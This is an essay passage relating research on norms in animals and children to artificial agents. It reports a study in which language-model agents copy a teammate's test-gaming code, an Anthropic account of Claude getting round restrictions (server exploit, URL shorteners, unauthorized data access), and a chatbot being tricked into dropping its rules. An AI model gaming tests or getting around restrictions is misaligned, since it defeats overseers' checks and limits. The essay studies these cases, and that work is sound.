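Norms are widespread among animals by the first standard, but may be found only in humans by the last. Researchers also tend to use definitions that favour their own theories. Sripada and Stich include a motive to comply for its own sake in their definition of a norm, and they expect violations to provoke punitive attitudes, so a special human mechanism seems necessary. Heyes defines normative behaviour without mentioning what goes on in the mind, which makes continuity with other animals seem natural.

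The chimpanzees in Riedl's experiment ignored thefts from others, whichever definition of norms we choose. A broad definition also leaves open what governs an individual's behaviour. A child who puts the blocks away purely out of habit takes part in a normative regularity as long as adults keep the pattern going, and Andrews and colleagues intend their definition to include such cases.

Further studies of the vervets could test whether residents groom a newcomer less, or chase it away, when it eats corn of the wrong colour. Heyes would accept such enforcement as evidence that vervets have norms if it was the reason newcomers switched. To show that residents were applying a standard rather than reacting to an unfamiliar sight they disliked, researchers would also have to make both colours equally familiar and make the right colour depend on the place. Residents might then object to blue corn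 only where their group eats pink, even when they had nothing to lose. This would be much like three-year-olds objecting to an ordinary action only at the game's location, and Heyes could explain both in the same way.

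## Norm-following in artificial systems

Tomasello (2025) proposes in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* that people who want to make artificial intelligence more human-like could learn from how biological agents evolved. His sequence of agents, from vertebrates that pursue goals to humans who hold themselves to shared standards, could also serve as a plan for building an artificial agent. The last stage is shared agency, which humans coordinate through language.

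Language comes late in this sequence, and the people who first used it would already have been pursuing goals and checking their own decisions. For language-model agents, the order is almost reversed. A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of human text, then gives it tools and a task. By Tomasello's standard, such an agent would have the vocabulary of obligation from the start but might lack the joint goals that made this vocabulary useful to people.

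Engineers don't have to build abilities in the order they evolved. But artificial agents let researchers test how much of norm-following an agent can learn without language and with only reward to guide it, which nobody could test on a child.

### Taboos learned from points

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of eight simulated agents in a small world where berries grew. Each agent was a separate neural network that began with random settings and saw only the pixels around it. It could turn, move or fire a "punishing beam" at another agent, but it had no concept of a norm or a punishment. Training adjusted each network towards actions that earned it points.

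Agents earned four points for each berry they ate, but pink berries were poisonous. A hundred time steps after eating a pink berry, an agent began to earn only one point per berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, and agents left to themselves never learned to avoid the pink ones.

In a second version, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. When an agent fired the beam, the shooter normally lost 20 points and the target lost 35. If the target had changed colour, the shooter gained 15 points instead.

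These payoffs are enough to produce both enforcement and compliance. Shooting a marked agent earns almost as many points as eating four berries, so agents learn to do it. If an agent that breaks a taboo is shot with probability *q*, eating even a harmless forbidden berry is worth 4 − 35*q* points on average, which is negative once *q* exceeds 4/35, or about 11 per cent. The agents first learned to stop shooting unmarked agents, then got better at shooting marked ones, and only then ate fewer of the forbidden berries.

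In a third version, the experimenters added a taboo on a harmless berry, which they called a "silly rule". Enforcing this taboo wasted effort, because every punishment reduced the group's total points. But the extra offences gave agents more practice at punishing, and better punishment taught them to avoid the poison sooner. In the middle of training, though not throughout, these groups earned more than groups with only the useful rule.

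The simulation supports Heyes on one point, since reward learning alone produced agents that followed rules and punished offences that hadn't affected them. But it can't settle her dispute with Sripada and Stich, because the experimenters chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. The 15-point reward takes the place of the punitive motive that Sripada and Stich think people inherit. Köster and colleagues say the points could represent either an internal or an external reward.

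Like children, the agents corrected others before they reliably followed the same standards themselves. The agents complied late because none of the agents around them could punish effectively at first. That explanation does not fit children, who grow up among adults who already enforce the rules.

### Habits that look like norms

The berry-eating agents seem to pass two of the tests for norm-governed action. They act against offenders even when they have lost nothing themselves, and they follow the rules when alone. Köster and colleagues took agents out of training and placed each one alone in a room with a single object. Agents from the third version avoided the harmless taboo berry even though nobody was there to punish them.

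These agents kept avoiding the berry because they weren't learning during the test, so they couldn't discover that eating it was now safe. A child who leaves a forbidden toy alone in an empty room may be following a rule, but the agents were more like a child who puts the blocks in the box out of habit, whether or not anyone is looking.

Their enforcement is no better evidence. An agent shoots when it sees a certain colour, even if it didn't see what the other agent ate. It also never sees its own mark, so it doesn't need to connect the berries it avoids with the offences it punishes. Avoiding a berry and shooting an offender could therefore be two unrelated habits, whereas a child who tells Max how to dax and then daxes that way herself seems to be applying one standard to both Max and herself.

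Changing the rule would be the most revealing test. The experimenters fixed the taboos in advance, and the agents could not be told about a change, so they would have had to learn a new taboo the way they learned the old ones, by being shot. Their behavior is trained compliance, even though it includes third-party enforcement.

### From points to precedent

Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who worked on the simulation, later helped to develop a theory that relies much less on reward. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and a sanction as anything that conveys approval or disapproval. Under this theory, a behaviour is normative if a sanctioning convention shared across a large group of strangers encourages it or discourages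 the alternative. For example, standing a certain distance from a stranger is a norm because people conventionally show disapproval when someone comes too close, even though nobody can state the correct distance.

To explain how an individual follows norms, Leibo and colleagues suppose that people have something like a language model in their brains. Given a situation and what came before it, a person generates a likely continuation, much as a language model generates the next word. They defend this as a useful model, without claiming that it describes what people are really like.

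Leibo and colleagues illustrate how language models differ from older systems with the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put lost phones aside. Safety researchers in 2016 expected this to be difficult because a designer would have to write a reward function that covered every such exception. A language model has learned that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to someone, so its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. According to Leibo and colleagues, such systems fail by losing track of their assigned role, as when a user tricks a chatbot into dropping its rules.

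The agents in this theory are much more flexible than the berry-eating agents, because they can learn a rule from a sentence and apply it in one setting but not another. The theory also defines norms by what a group approves of. Leibo and colleagues accept that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. An agent that continues whatever pattern it finds has no obvious reason to resist when its group begins to approve of breaking a rule.

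### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether language-model agents would follow a written rule when a group seemed to approve of breaking it. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to get around the tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass anyway, for example with code that just returned the expected answer, counted as cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

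Some agents worked in teams and could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, labelled to show whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Vaid then planted records, changing one feature of them at a time. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

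| What the agent had in front of it | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

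The comparison between an accepted cheat and a reversed one resembles the experiments in which Max builds with blocks after saying "dax" or "build", because the code is identical and only its status differs. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, and in their written reasoning agents often cited acceptance as their reason for copying. If this explanation is right, these agents were responding to a kind of standard, but they followed the group's practice over the rule in their instructions.

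Two other explanations fit the results. Agents could see a working method in the teammate's code, which would explain why many copied it even after a rejection. Acceptance also predicts success, so an agent whose only goal was for its work to pass would respond to the label as the berry-eaters responded to points, without treating anything as permitted or forbidden.

But the written rule may still have influenced the agents. Working alone, most of them followed it after reading it once, which none of the berry-eaters could have done. When the cheat was unlabeled, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. People also break rules more readily when they see that others have, so following a bad example doesn't show that an agent lacks the norm.

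The AI reviewer, which was the same model as the workers, approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat went on to cheat. The model could reliably recognise a breach as a reviewer, but often committed the same breach when it had to get code accepted. The young children in Boston who said they should share half their stickers and then kept most of them showed a similar gap. That gap was smaller among older children, but the agents had fixed settings, so theirs could not narrow through development.

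Cheating also carried over to new problems. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of this difference disappeared (39 per cent compared with 32).

Agents showed little sign of enforcing the rule on their own initiative; the honest agents posted warnings because Vaid had arranged for them to. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that shared exploits on a message board, and finds no evidence so far that any of them tried to report or stop the others. The agents that found the board may already have been looking for ways to cheat, which would make them unlikely to do either.

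Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Gonzalez-Cabrera suggests measuring how far someone endorses a norm by how little their compliance depends on outside reward. By that measure, gpt-5.6-luna endorsed this rule weakly and Claude Opus 5.5 strongly. But Claude Opus 5.5 could have complied out of habit, which is just as insensitive to reward, and the instructions asked it to report the test. The result also may not extend to other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

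### Restrictions treated as obstacles

Claude models have also broken restrictions in less controlled settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that should have required a token or a fee. In other cases, it used URL shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

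Infants of about 11 months learn to reach around a glass barrier for a toy. They break no rule in doing so, because the barrier is only a physical obstacle. An artificial agent that shortens an address to get past a limit may be treating the limit in the same way, as a fact about its tool that makes the task harder. A person who understood the limit as a prohibition would see that using a shortened address violates it as much as using the full one.

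In these cases, the restriction didn't govern what Claude did, at least not as a standard with a purpose. The report can't show how often this happens, because it collects examples of failures and doesn't count the times Claude met a restriction and stopped. It also can't show whether Claude failed to recognise a prohibition, like a toddler who doesn't know the rule, or recognised it and gave the task more weight, like a driver who knows the speed limit but speeds because he is late.

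Anthropic responded by cutting off web access in all its internal tests, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This was a sensible precaution, but like moving forbidden toys to a higher shelf, it prevents the breach without changing how the model treats a restriction it could get around.

### Teaching a model why

Developers would prefer models that behave well without having to be prevented from misbehaving. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions run out, while remaining under human oversight. The new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to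 human intent (the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance. OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct a model within them, and users direct it within what developers allow.

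OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), the company acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully meet the revised Model Spec and hopes new training will help them internalise it. The aim is close to Kochanska's committed compliance, which needs no prompting.

A model that has learned the reason for a rule can use that reason when the rule's wording doesn't fit a case. For example, if it has learned that a limit on web access exists to keep it away from certain sites, it can infer that the limit also covers shortened addresses for those sites. But a model trained on text can learn to recite reasons as easily as rules, so testing whether it applies a reason requires cases where the reason and the wording call for different actions.

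In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related criticism that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations support the same answer. The child who has only ever put away wooden blocks presents the same difficulty. If every example fits both "do what the user wants" and "do what is good for the user", a model can get them all right having learned either principle. Mowshowitz otherwise finds the new Spec much like the old one, which he considers a solid document.

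### Whether anything is missing

Philosophers and social scientists disagree about whether a future agent that passed all these tests would be governed by norms. Such an agent would follow a new rule after hearing it once, obey restrictions it could evade, object when its teammates cheated, and correct its own mistakes even when no check could catch them.

*Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that an individual can't have agency alone, because agency depends on social interaction and can't be separated from accountability. It also warns that calling models agents could let companies shift the blame for harm onto a neural network. Anthropic's cases illustrate the point about accountability, since the company, not Claude, had to answer for what Claude had done. Anthropic notified the agencies whose websites were involved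 and briefed the White House.

But parents also answer for what a toddler breaks, and she may still be following rules of her own accord. Timaite and Castelle could reply that adults also demand apologies from toddlers, which draws them into a practice where they will eventually answer for themselves. It isn't clear that retraining does the same for a model.

Someone might instead think that an agent needs something at stake. On Tomasello's account of obligation, Lena minds Tom's complaint because she wants to remain someone he would work with. A berry-eater that gets shot loses 35 points, but the points are only a signal that adjusts its network, and it is hard to see what the agent has lost. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, object more generally to treating language models as agents. In their view these systems are models, which need not have the properties of what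 they model, so a fluent statement about duty would not show that a system has duties.

The opposing position is that the right functional organisation is enough. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a set of capacities that work together, such as representing the environment, pursuing goals, monitoring one's own plans and learning from error. These capacities come in degrees, so a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have a little agency. They list self-regulation in light of norms among the more sophisticated capacities, along with emotion and self-reflection, and nothing in their account restricts it to living things.

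A functionalist can answer the argument about stakes in the same way. If a signal made an agent dwell on a breach, try to repair it and choose differently next time, it would do what guilt does, and the critic would have to say what else guilt involves. Many people would answer that guilt feels bad. The dispute is then about whether artificial systems can feel anything, which no test of rule-following can show.

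The argument from accountability is stronger against the claim that an artificial agent has obligations than against the claim that norms govern it. Darwall describes a man who strictly follows a norm of never stepping on anyone's foot but denies that anybody can demand this of him. An artificial agent could be in the same position if it applied a rule as a standard to itself and its teammates. To have an obligation as well, it would have to owe the conduct to someone who could rightly complain to the agent itself. At present, people complain to the company that made it.
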